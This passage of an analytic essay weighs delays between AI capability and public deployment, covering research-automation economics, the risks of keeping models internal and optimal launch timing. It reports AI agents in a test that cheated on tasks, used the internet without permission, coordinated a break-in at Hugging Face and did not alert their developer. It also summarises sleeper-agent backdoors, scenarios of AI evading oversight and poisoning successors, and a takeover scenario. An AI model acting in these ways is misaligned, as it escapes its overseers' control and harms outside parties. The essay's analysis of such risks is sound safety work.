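The parameter λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. This growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

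The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if the first took 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume. The first row uses their average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The last row uses the same β but a λ of 0.62.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| *r* = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
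| *r* = 0.61 | 4.5 months | 5.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 13.3 |

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At the average value, AI would advance at ten times today's pace after about a year and a half of full automation.

The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval includes values below 1, and in one of those it runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1, because there are physical limits to what a given amount of compute can do.

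A stall would also make the estimates less reliable. They come from years in which developers were rapidly buying more chips, so some apparent software progress may have come from the added chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that *r* would be lower if compute grew slowly or not at all, as it would if the money ran out. How much lower depends partly on whether researchers can test ideas at a small scale. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce this kind of acceleration.

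Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. That is much harder in biology, where testing an idea can take months in a laboratory. A developer with few customers would also collect less feedback on how its models perform in ordinary work.

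Some research tasks may be hard to automate and hold up all the others. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that this need not prevent explosive progress if other tasks are automated quickly enough, but there is little data on which tasks would be hard to automate. Training runs can also take three months or more, however quickly AI can design the next one.

The recent speed-up counts against the most pessimistic view of compute. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without hitting a compute bottleneck, though he thinks one could still appear later. Anthropic was buying more compute throughout, so its experience doesn't show what would happen to a developer that had to stop buying it.

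### Governments as customers

Governments could fund AI development even if the public did not buy the products, just as they funded nuclear warheads regardless of how civil reactors fared. But the contracts they have announced with frontier developers are much too small to sustain that development. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the four contracts would have paid for about two weeks of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026.

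Government budgets are large enough to pay for much more. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, although most of that was for drones and other vehicles, not for training frontier models. The US spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, and 5% of that would cover all the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. In 2025, the European Commission announced that it would set aside €20 billion to help build large AI data centres, which is slightly more than Anthropic spends on research compute in a year.

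Increasing state funding that much would take time and political support. A legislature might agree during a crisis, or if it believed a rival country was pulling ahead. It would be harder to persuade if voters' dislike of AI had caused the stall.

Government customers also make demands. In early 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company with many other customers can withstand such a dispute, but one that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income might have to give in.

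### An illustration of two paths

The following comparison is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses Tadepalli's formula and sets the pace of progress before sales fall at 1.

On the path without substitutes, a developer loses half of its research compute in the first year and half of the remainder in the second, while its research labour stays the same. On the path with substitutes, a government steps in after the first year and keeps compute at half its original level, while better AI doubles the effective research labour every year.

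| Year after sales fall | Compute without substitutes | Pace | Compute with substitutes | Labour with substitutes | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.73 | 50% | 2 times | 1.07 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.54 | 50% | 4 times | 1.57 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.54 | 50% | 8 times | 2.30 |

Over three years, the developer with neither government money nor automated research makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 1.8 years. Government money alone raises this to 2.2 years' worth, automated research alone to 3.9, and both together to 4.9. In this example, automating research helps much more than government money does.

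That result depends heavily on the formula, which lets labour replace compute without limit. If the pace of progress could never exceed the share of compute that remained, the developer would make only 1.5 years' worth of progress with government money and one year's worth without it, however good its AI researchers were. AI researchers also need chips to run on, so a developer short of compute might not be able to double its effective labour every year.

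### How capability and use could stay apart for years

The gap between AI capability and deployment is easiest to sustain if sales don't fall. A developer can sell weaker models, use the revenue to train stronger ones, and keep those for its own staff. This resembles what the leading companies are doing in late 2026, and it could continue as long as no rival sells something much better. Once a rival does, customers can leave quickly, and the developer has to either release its best model or lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

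If sales collapse, someone has to keep funding AI development for reasons other than current revenue. Investors might do so if they thought the stall was temporary. A two-year ban on release would delay their returns, whereas proof that customers didn't want the product would probably end them. Investors might also fund automated research itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. But a company that succeeded would still need to earn money from the result, perhaps by charging a few customers very high prices or by using the AI to design its own products.

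Progress would also have to continue with little growth in compute. That is most plausible in programming, mathematics and AI research, where a model can check its own work without customers. It is much less plausible in medicine or robotics, where developers need trials and experience outside the company. After several years without wide use, unreleased models might be far ahead of public ones at writing software but only slightly better at treating patients.

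## Does keeping AI inside the company make losing control of it less likely?

A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff exposes far fewer people and machines to it. But the staff may be using it to build the next model, and outsiders can't see whether anything has gone wrong. Keeping AI inside the company therefore makes some accidents less likely, but does little to stop an AI with unintended goals from shaping its successors. It doesn't fully protect outsiders either. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never planned to release broke into another company's computers.

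### The case for keeping a model inside

An internal model runs on computers that its developer controls. If it misbehaves, the company can switch it off without disrupting outside users such as hospitals or banks. Staff also have time to study it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) warns about unreleased models but approves of companies spending months testing a model before release.

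*Beware delaying public deployment* argues for earlier release, but accepts that an AI would need to be more capable to take over the world from inside a company than after a public release. An internal model would have to escape or act through the company, whereas a public model already has millions of users and access to many of their computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI does harm only once someone deploys it also seems to support keeping a model inside the company. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that people can control an AI even if its goals are wrong, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A company can more easily restrict what a model can access when only its own staff use it.

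However, if internal use counts as deployment, their premise supports leaving a dangerous model switched off. It gives much less support to a stall in which the company keeps using the model but does not release it to the public.

### How a flaw could reach the next model

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, made the opposite case in its April 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. It argued that a company has commercial reasons to make a product safe, because customers may leave if it misbehaves, but that these reasons are weaker for a tool only employees use. Safeguards can also make a model less useful, so a company may be tempted to weaken them for its own staff. Companies usually test a product before launch, but they may discover what an internal model can do mainly by using it.

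An internal model may also have access to more sensitive systems. A model that helps with AI research needs computing power and the company's code, and it could end up with permission to change its own training or its successor's. Apollo's researchers acknowledged that they had no public evidence of what access companies actually allowed.

This access becomes dangerous when an AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Misalignment can arise because training rewards the wrong behaviour, or because good behaviour in training does not carry over to real work. A misaligned AI might also scheme, that is, pursue its goals covertly and strategically.

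Apollo's researchers imagined an AI whose job is to improve AI research. At first it saves the company a lot of money, so the company gives it more freedom. Then it runs into obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews and people who want to change its instructions. If it gets better results whenever it works around an obstacle, training may teach it to treat human oversight as another obstacle, even if nobody gave it a malicious goal.

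Such an AI could then influence the model that replaces it. Chan and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors, though they don't claim this has happened. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed all safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. The experiment showed that tests can miss a serious flaw, but it is weaker evidence that such flaws arise by accident, because the researchers put them there on purpose.

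Faster research would leave people less time to notice a problem. Apollo's researchers started from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer needs only a third of the computing power to get the same performance. They then supposed that AI raised the improvement to ninefold a year. Since a ninefold improvement is two threefold improvements in a row, the progress that used to take a year would take six months.

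Apollo's researchers called this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it would make progress twice as fast, not three times. METR happens to have estimated the same speed-up for Anthropic. METR was not measuring algorithmic efficiency, but its estimate makes Apollo's hypothetical pace look much less far-fetched.

Faster research also makes any fixed delay in release riskier. Suppose a company builds a new model every three months, using the last one to help, and releases each model nine months after building it. A flaw could reach three successors before the public has used the original. If the company speeds up to one model every six weeks, the flaw could reach six in the same nine months.

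Outsiders might not notice the acceleration. Governments can watch for new data centres, but Apollo's researchers pointed out that a company might make rapid progress through better software, without buying more hardware.

### The argument for a small internal-public gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* uses this reasoning to argue against making safety depend on a check just before release. It illustrates the problem with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project. In late 2027, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates its company's research and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

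The company could in theory refuse to release such an AI, but the author doubts that this would work. The AI might appear safe, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would pressure the company to release something so useful. The AI might also escape, or someone might steal it.

Theft is a realistic concern. Delaney and Acharya describe a RAND scale with five security levels, the highest of which should withstand the world's most elite attackers. Google said it had aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with the second level. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, another developer.

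The author therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal deployment. Earlier release would also give more safety researchers access to the best models. The author would prefer the company to release a model that can automate all or nearly all AI research before using it for that research. A model that is too dangerous to use either inside or outside the company may also be too dangerous to train.

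This argument is weaker for deliberate deception than for accidental flaws. Millions of users will put a model in situations that testers never thought of, so they may well discover an accidental flaw, but an AI that can fool its developer's safety team can probably fool its users too. Release more reliably shows people how *capable* AI has become, which might persuade them to demand limits on internal use.

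The author is also "far from confident" that policies that delay release do more harm than good. Delaying release might be a first step towards slowing development. Using a model internally might also help a company learn whether the model's goals are safe, though the author would prefer companies to start with work less sensitive than AI research. One reader commented that an internal model was much more likely to take over than a public one. If so, the most important decision is whether to use the model internally at all.

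### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest evidence about internal AI comes from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. To test how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to work separately and without internet access. According to *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026), about 1,200 of them made contact with one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

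OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced similar cheating. Some agents refused to take part in the attack. Basu reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

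OpenAI had missed early signs of trouble. One of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious this was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

As Apollo's researchers had feared, the internal model had weaker safeguards than a public product, because OpenAI had not applied all of ChatGPT's protections to the tests. When OpenAI later ran the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

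An earlier public release would not have prevented the incident, though. Before releasing a model, companies need to find out whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure this. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped much more. The agents were also pursuing a test score, so the incident is not direct evidence that an AI would pass long-term goals to its successors.

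It also showed one advantage of keeping a model internal. OpenAI could isolate the model responsible without taking a product away from anyone. The company paused some training on models it did plan to release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat the attack as the most prominent of several recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and offer their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The attack counts against their earlier claim that AI does harm in deployment rather than development, because OpenAI was still testing the model. But it gives some support to their claim that people can control an AI with the wrong goals, since ordinary monitoring would probably have caught these agents in time.

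OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but outsiders know only part of what happened. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently for six days but covered only a small part of the episode. Basu notes that the researchers had so much data that they relied on AI to analyse it, and that the AI sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

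A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that calling the agents "rogue" distracts from decisions by the company's managers. They have a point, since OpenAI chose which safeguards to apply and continued the tests after the early signs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that EU rules may not cover the model, so the EU may have less power to investigate.

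### What the companies say about their strongest models

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that the companies can safely release their best models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates there. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

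The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't verify their descriptions of the models, but neither company's reply contradicted them. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected directly to reserving dangerous models for internal use, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

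Anthropic had taken a similar position three months earlier. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assessed misalignment that the company knew about or that might appear only in some situations, and judged catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. The report covered an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Anthropic's best public model at the time. The company reviews models before deploying them internally as well as before releasing them.

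Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in a short review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will rise as models improve, whether or not the company releases them.

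METR reached a similar conclusion about automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Outside testing without a public release

A company doesn't have to release a model for outsiders to examine it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further and give outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic began giving six METR staff such access in October, and that it cannot veto publication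 of their risk analysis.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that limited access of this kind would miss most of the benefits of a public release. This is probably true of public awareness, since six evaluators can't show millions of people what AI can do. But evaluators can be better at detecting hidden goals than customers, who see only the model's answers, because evaluators can also examine how the company trained the model and what it has been doing inside the company.

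The greater weakness of these arrangements is that the evaluators depend on the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic also heavily redacted METR's November assessment, which shows how much control a company can keep over the evidence evaluators publish.

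Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment, or placing auditors or supervisors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Evaluators with legal backing would be harder to dismiss. Apollo's proposals rely more on the companies. Each company would test a model for scheming before using it internally, limit who can use it, and create a board to oversee internal deployment. The company would also share information about the model with government agencies and plan with them for emergencies.

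### Rivals, and a larger target

Public release also helps competitors, who can distill the model or use it for their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes this as plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, because it speeds up AI development and shrinks the top company's lead. A smaller lead could make loss of control more likely, because a company with a rival close behind has less time for safety work. Companies can block customers from using a model for advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, but they can't always tell what a customer is working on.

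A misaligned public model with access to thousands of companies' systems also has more opportunities to cause harm than one confined to its developer. Switching it off becomes more expensive once those companies rely on it. But an internal model may be able to influence the next model, which an ordinary customer's copy cannot do.

A stall reduces the total risk only if it removes more risk from public models than it adds from internal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance of losing control through a public model and a 2% chance through an internal one. Stopping public release removes the first risk, but if secrecy and weaker safeguards raise the second to 3%, the total stays the same.

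Nobody can measure these probabilities reliably, but as models get better at AI research, a larger share of the risk is likely to come from their use inside the company, and delaying only public release will do less good.

### Which stalls reduce the risk

The effect of a stall depends mainly on whether the company can keep using the model to build its successor.

| Kind of stall | What the company can still do | Effect on the risk of losing control |
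|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds the model from the public | Use it for research and build the next one | Protects outside systems at first, but does not stop flaws passing to successors |
| Law or liability blocks release only | The same | The same |
| The model costs too much for ordinary customers | Use it for the most valuable work, including research | Little reduction |
| Chips or electricity run short | Use the model, but train successors more slowly | Some reduction if the shortage slows research |
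| Customers reject a model that is on sale | Use it, but with less revenue | Some reduction, especially if development slows |
| The developer or a government stops internal use too | Store the model or study it in isolation | Large reduction for as long as the stop lasts |

If customers reject the model, few important systems come to depend on it, but outside researchers can still sign up and study it. This is an advantage over the other stalls that don't restrict the company's own use of the model. The lost revenue may also slow work on its successor, unless governments or investors replace the money.

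Stopping internal use reduces the risk most directly, because a model that no one is running cannot do research or influence its successor. The company still has to protect the stored copy from theft and resist using the model again when a rival catches up. Stopping also doesn't prevent that rival from losing control of its own AI.

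## How long a wait between capability and deployment is worth its cost?

While a company holds back an AI that could help cure diseases, people go on dying of those diseases, even if the wait makes the AI safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated how long a wait would be worth it for people alive today. His answers were usually between zero and a few years. Giving weight to future generations can lengthen the wait to decades. On either view, an accidental stall is unlikely to end at the right time.

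### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, where launching means deploying it on a large scale. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence led to a cure for ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, and would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of immediately killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

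(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. A patient who refuses the surgery still dies, and about 170,000 people die during each day of delay.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, when the AI might be safer.

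### A rule for when to launch

To compare launch dates, let *m*<sub>0</sub> be a person's yearly risk of death before launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let *p* be the probability that launching causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Safety work reduces *p* at a rate *k*, so after *t* years *p* has fallen from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>.

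Waiting slightly longer has two benefits. It reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each person 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years of life, and people also live through the extra time before launch. The cost is that some of them die before launch and lose the (1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> years they could have expected. The best time to launch is when the benefits and the cost of waiting are equal:

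*kp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> + 1 = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

Multiplying by *m*<sub>1</sub> and solving for *p* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*k* + *m*<sub>0</sub>)

If the risk is already at or below this level, waiting does not help.

Suppose the starting risk is 20% and *k* is 0.5, so safety work removes about 39% of the remaining risk each year. With Bostrom's life expectancies, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400. The best time to launch is after about 2.9 years, when the risk has fallen to about 4.6%. Launching then gives an average life expectancy of about 1,244 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch.

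The starting risks and values of *k* in this example and the table below are illustrations, not estimates.

| *k* | Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 32% | None | 8.7 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 0.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 0.3 | 26% | 7.5% | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
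| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |

The longest waits are worthwhile when safety work moves at a moderate speed, because very slow work achieves little during a wait and very fast work is soon finished.

Bostrom's best wait rises from 2.9 to 3.0 years if he assumes that people care 3% less about each successive year, and falls to 2.1 years if he also assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life now. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and accounting for this reluctance to gamble lengthens the best wait.

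### Why the first months matter most

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once a powerful system exists, followed by diminishing returns. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the time before the system exists Phase 1, and divides the time afterwards into four parts.

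| Phase | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast, because researchers can finally study the real system |
| 2b | About a year | Fast, though the easiest problems are gone |
| 2c | Several years | About as fast as in Phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow, mostly through fundamental research |

Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone halves in the first three months, halves again over the following year, and then falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best time to launch is after 15 months, when it has fallen to 5%. Fifteen months is still the best wait if the risk starts at 70%, even though the launch then has a 17.5% chance of killing everyone. After that point, the risk falls too slowly to make up for the deaths during a longer wait.

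Bostrom advises developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, even speeding up Phase 1 is worthwhile, because researchers then reach the productive early months sooner.

Testing can improve on a fixed delay. In another version of the model, the developer initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Leaving safety progress aside, one pass would lower the developer's estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Unless the system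 was very dangerous to begin with, this usually means launching within a year or two.

Real tests may be much less informative, because a dangerous AI could pass them by hiding its goals. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### When the wait itself is dangerous

The simple rule assumes that AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. But a company that withholds a model may be using it to build a more capable and less controllable successor. Suppose safety work alone would reduce the risk at a rate of 0.5, while internal development raises it at a rate of 0.4. The net value of *k* is then 0.1, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% falls from 2.9 years to 0.3 years. This example illustrates how the rule works and is not a result from Bostrom's paper.

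Although the wait is shorter, the company would be launching with a risk of 19% instead of 4.6%, and average life expectancy would be about 124 years lower. When *k* is 0.1, waiting for the best moment gains each person less than two months over launching immediately. Stopping the dangerous internal development would therefore help far more than choosing a better release date. If internal development raised the risk faster than safety work reduced it, *k* would be negative, and every month of waiting would make the launch more dangerous.

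This is also why Bostrom's advice differs so much from that of *Beware delaying public deployment*, which favors slowing development over delaying release. He treats the time after capability arrives as the best time for safety work, whereas the essay treats it as the time when a flawed AI can shape its successors. Both could be right about different companies. Bostrom's calculation fits a company that stores its model and studies it in isolation, but not one that gives the model most of its research work.

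Other dangers during the wait also belong in *m*<sub>0</sub>. Bostrom suggests that AI just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. A 1% yearly chance of misuse that killed everyone would raise *m*<sub>0</sub> from 2.5% to 3.5% and shorten the best wait from 2.9 years to 2.3. If the same event killed a tenth of humanity, *m*<sub>0</sub> would rise by only 0.1 percentage points and the best wait would hardly change. These figures assume that a successful launch ends the danger. If releasing the AI helped attackers, some of the danger would continue after launch, which would be a reason to wait longer.

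Better medicine would also make a longer wait worthwhile. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, because most people alive today could expect to live that long.

### What changes when future generations count

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view). On an impersonal view, people who might be born later count too. Someone who dies of old age during the wait loses their own future, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Avoiding extinction is therefore worth a much longer wait on this view.

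In 2021, Binder published a simpler model, which Bostrom cites as earlier work. It ignores years of life and looks for the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. Humanity faces a yearly background risk of extinction, *b*, from threats such as nuclear war, and a safe superintelligence would remove it. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing at a proportional rate of exactly *b*. If the launch risk falls at rate *k*, this happens when

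*p* = *b* / (*k* + *b*)

This is Bostrom's rule with extinction risk in place of the risk of ordinary death, and no risk left after a safe launch. The answers differ mostly because an average person's risk of death is 2.5% a year, while the background risk of extinction might be 0.1% a year.

One critic of Bostrom's paper tried a compromise in which people alive today give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. The table shows the results of all three approaches for a starting risk of 20%.

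| What counts | Launch risk and wait if *k* = 0.5 | Launch risk and wait if *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people alive today | 4.6%, after 2.9 years | 19%, after 0.3 years |
| The same, but they give up a tenth of it | 0.2%, after 9 years | 7%, after 11 years |
| Humanity's survival, with *b* = 0.1% | 0.2%, after 9 years | 1%, after 30 years |

If safety progress is slow, the best wait for humanity's survival is about a hundred times as long as the best wait for people alive today. If progress is faster, waiting nine years is about right for humanity's survival but no better for people alive today than launching immediately. Measuring AI risk could not settle this disagreement, because it is about whose interests matter.

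Even on the impersonal view, waiting can become too dangerous. If misuse of existing AI raised the background risk of extinction to 1% a year, the 30-year wait in the table would shrink to about 8 years.

Binder also worried about decision-makers who care mainly about their own survival. Suppose a government sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction. If *k* is 0.1, it does best to launch once the risk has fallen to 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until it reaches 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could then do more harm than good, because the government would launch instead of waiting.

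### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is especially troubled that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, because Bostrom's earlier work did much to make them a central concern in debates about extinction. Bostrom's paper openly states this limitation and does not endorse any particular policy. Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom deny that he is recommending haste, even though many readers come away with that message. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for later.

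Häggström argues that even among people alive today, few care only about the length and quality of their own lives. Someone might turn down a thousand more years of life if it came with a 20% risk of human extinction, and it would be paternalistic to overrule them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he expects these preferences roughly to cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a longer wait for her grandson's sake while the grandson might want a shorter one for hers. This doesn't answer Häggström's objection, because the grandson may also want there to be people in 200 years.

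Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, although a patient normally must consent before surgery. Häggström fears what would happen if policymakers took the paper's calculation literally.

In an online discussion of the paper, critics pointed out that the ethical assumptions largely determine the answer. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete moral theory, but that it might be part of a better one, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments already give little weight to people in the distant future, or even to foreigners alive today. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. This is a good answer, because a government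 that spends little on people in the year 2300 would still be horrified by a plan with a 17.5% chance of ending humanity in 15 months.

Other critics noted that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and that only a few people might get the long lives. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The go/no-go model would then favour a launch that hardly anyone would accept, one that was certain to kill 97% of people but let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because the average would still be 42 years.

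Critics also asked why the paper gives so little attention to extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far.

The calculation does draw attention to a real harm from waiting that is easy to ignore and affects some people much more than others. In the example with a 20% starting risk and *k* of 0.5, the best wait is less than five months for someone with ten years left to live and 3.7 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a society that prioritizes the worst off should wait less. Healthy officials deciding how long everyone should wait may overlook this harm.

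### Would an accidental stall end at the right time?

In all these models, someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom stresses that nobody has that much control, and lists 14 ways in which a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without making AI safer. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, and an exemption for national security might move it into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability could jump when it ended, and people would have had less practice living with weaker AI.

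Some of these problems apply mainly to pauses in development. A deployment stall avoids the mistake of pausing before the real system exists, but it can still leave an overhang of unused capability.

An accidental stall can also end whether or not the AI has become safer. If a model is too expensive to run, the stall ends when chips become cheaper. If companies can't get insurance, it ends when insurers agree to cover them. A stall caused by public anger might end after an election or continue for a generation.

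American reactor construction stalled for decades, even though engineers developed safer designs in the meantime. An AI stall that long would be far too long for people alive today in nearly all of Bostrom's scenarios. In his main worked example, any stall of more than about nine years leaves them worse off than an immediate launch with a 20% risk of extinction.

Even a deliberate wait could drag on. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer beside cold water who keeps deciding to get in a minute later. Leaders might want to postpone the launch each time the date arrived. If they were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own reasons to prefer more delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but it becomes more of a concern if a single company or international body controls the decision.

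Competition can also end a stall too soon. If a rival released a similar model after six months, the company in the main worked example would face pressure to launch with a risk of about 16%, more than three times the best level.

A stall reduces risk only if someone uses the time for safety work, and a company that has lost customers may have less money for it. A rule that allowed deployment once a system met a safety standard would tie the length of the wait to the risk much more closely than high costs or public anger do. Bostrom thinks such a rule could in theory be better than a ban, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough criteria.

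### Who could arrange a wait?

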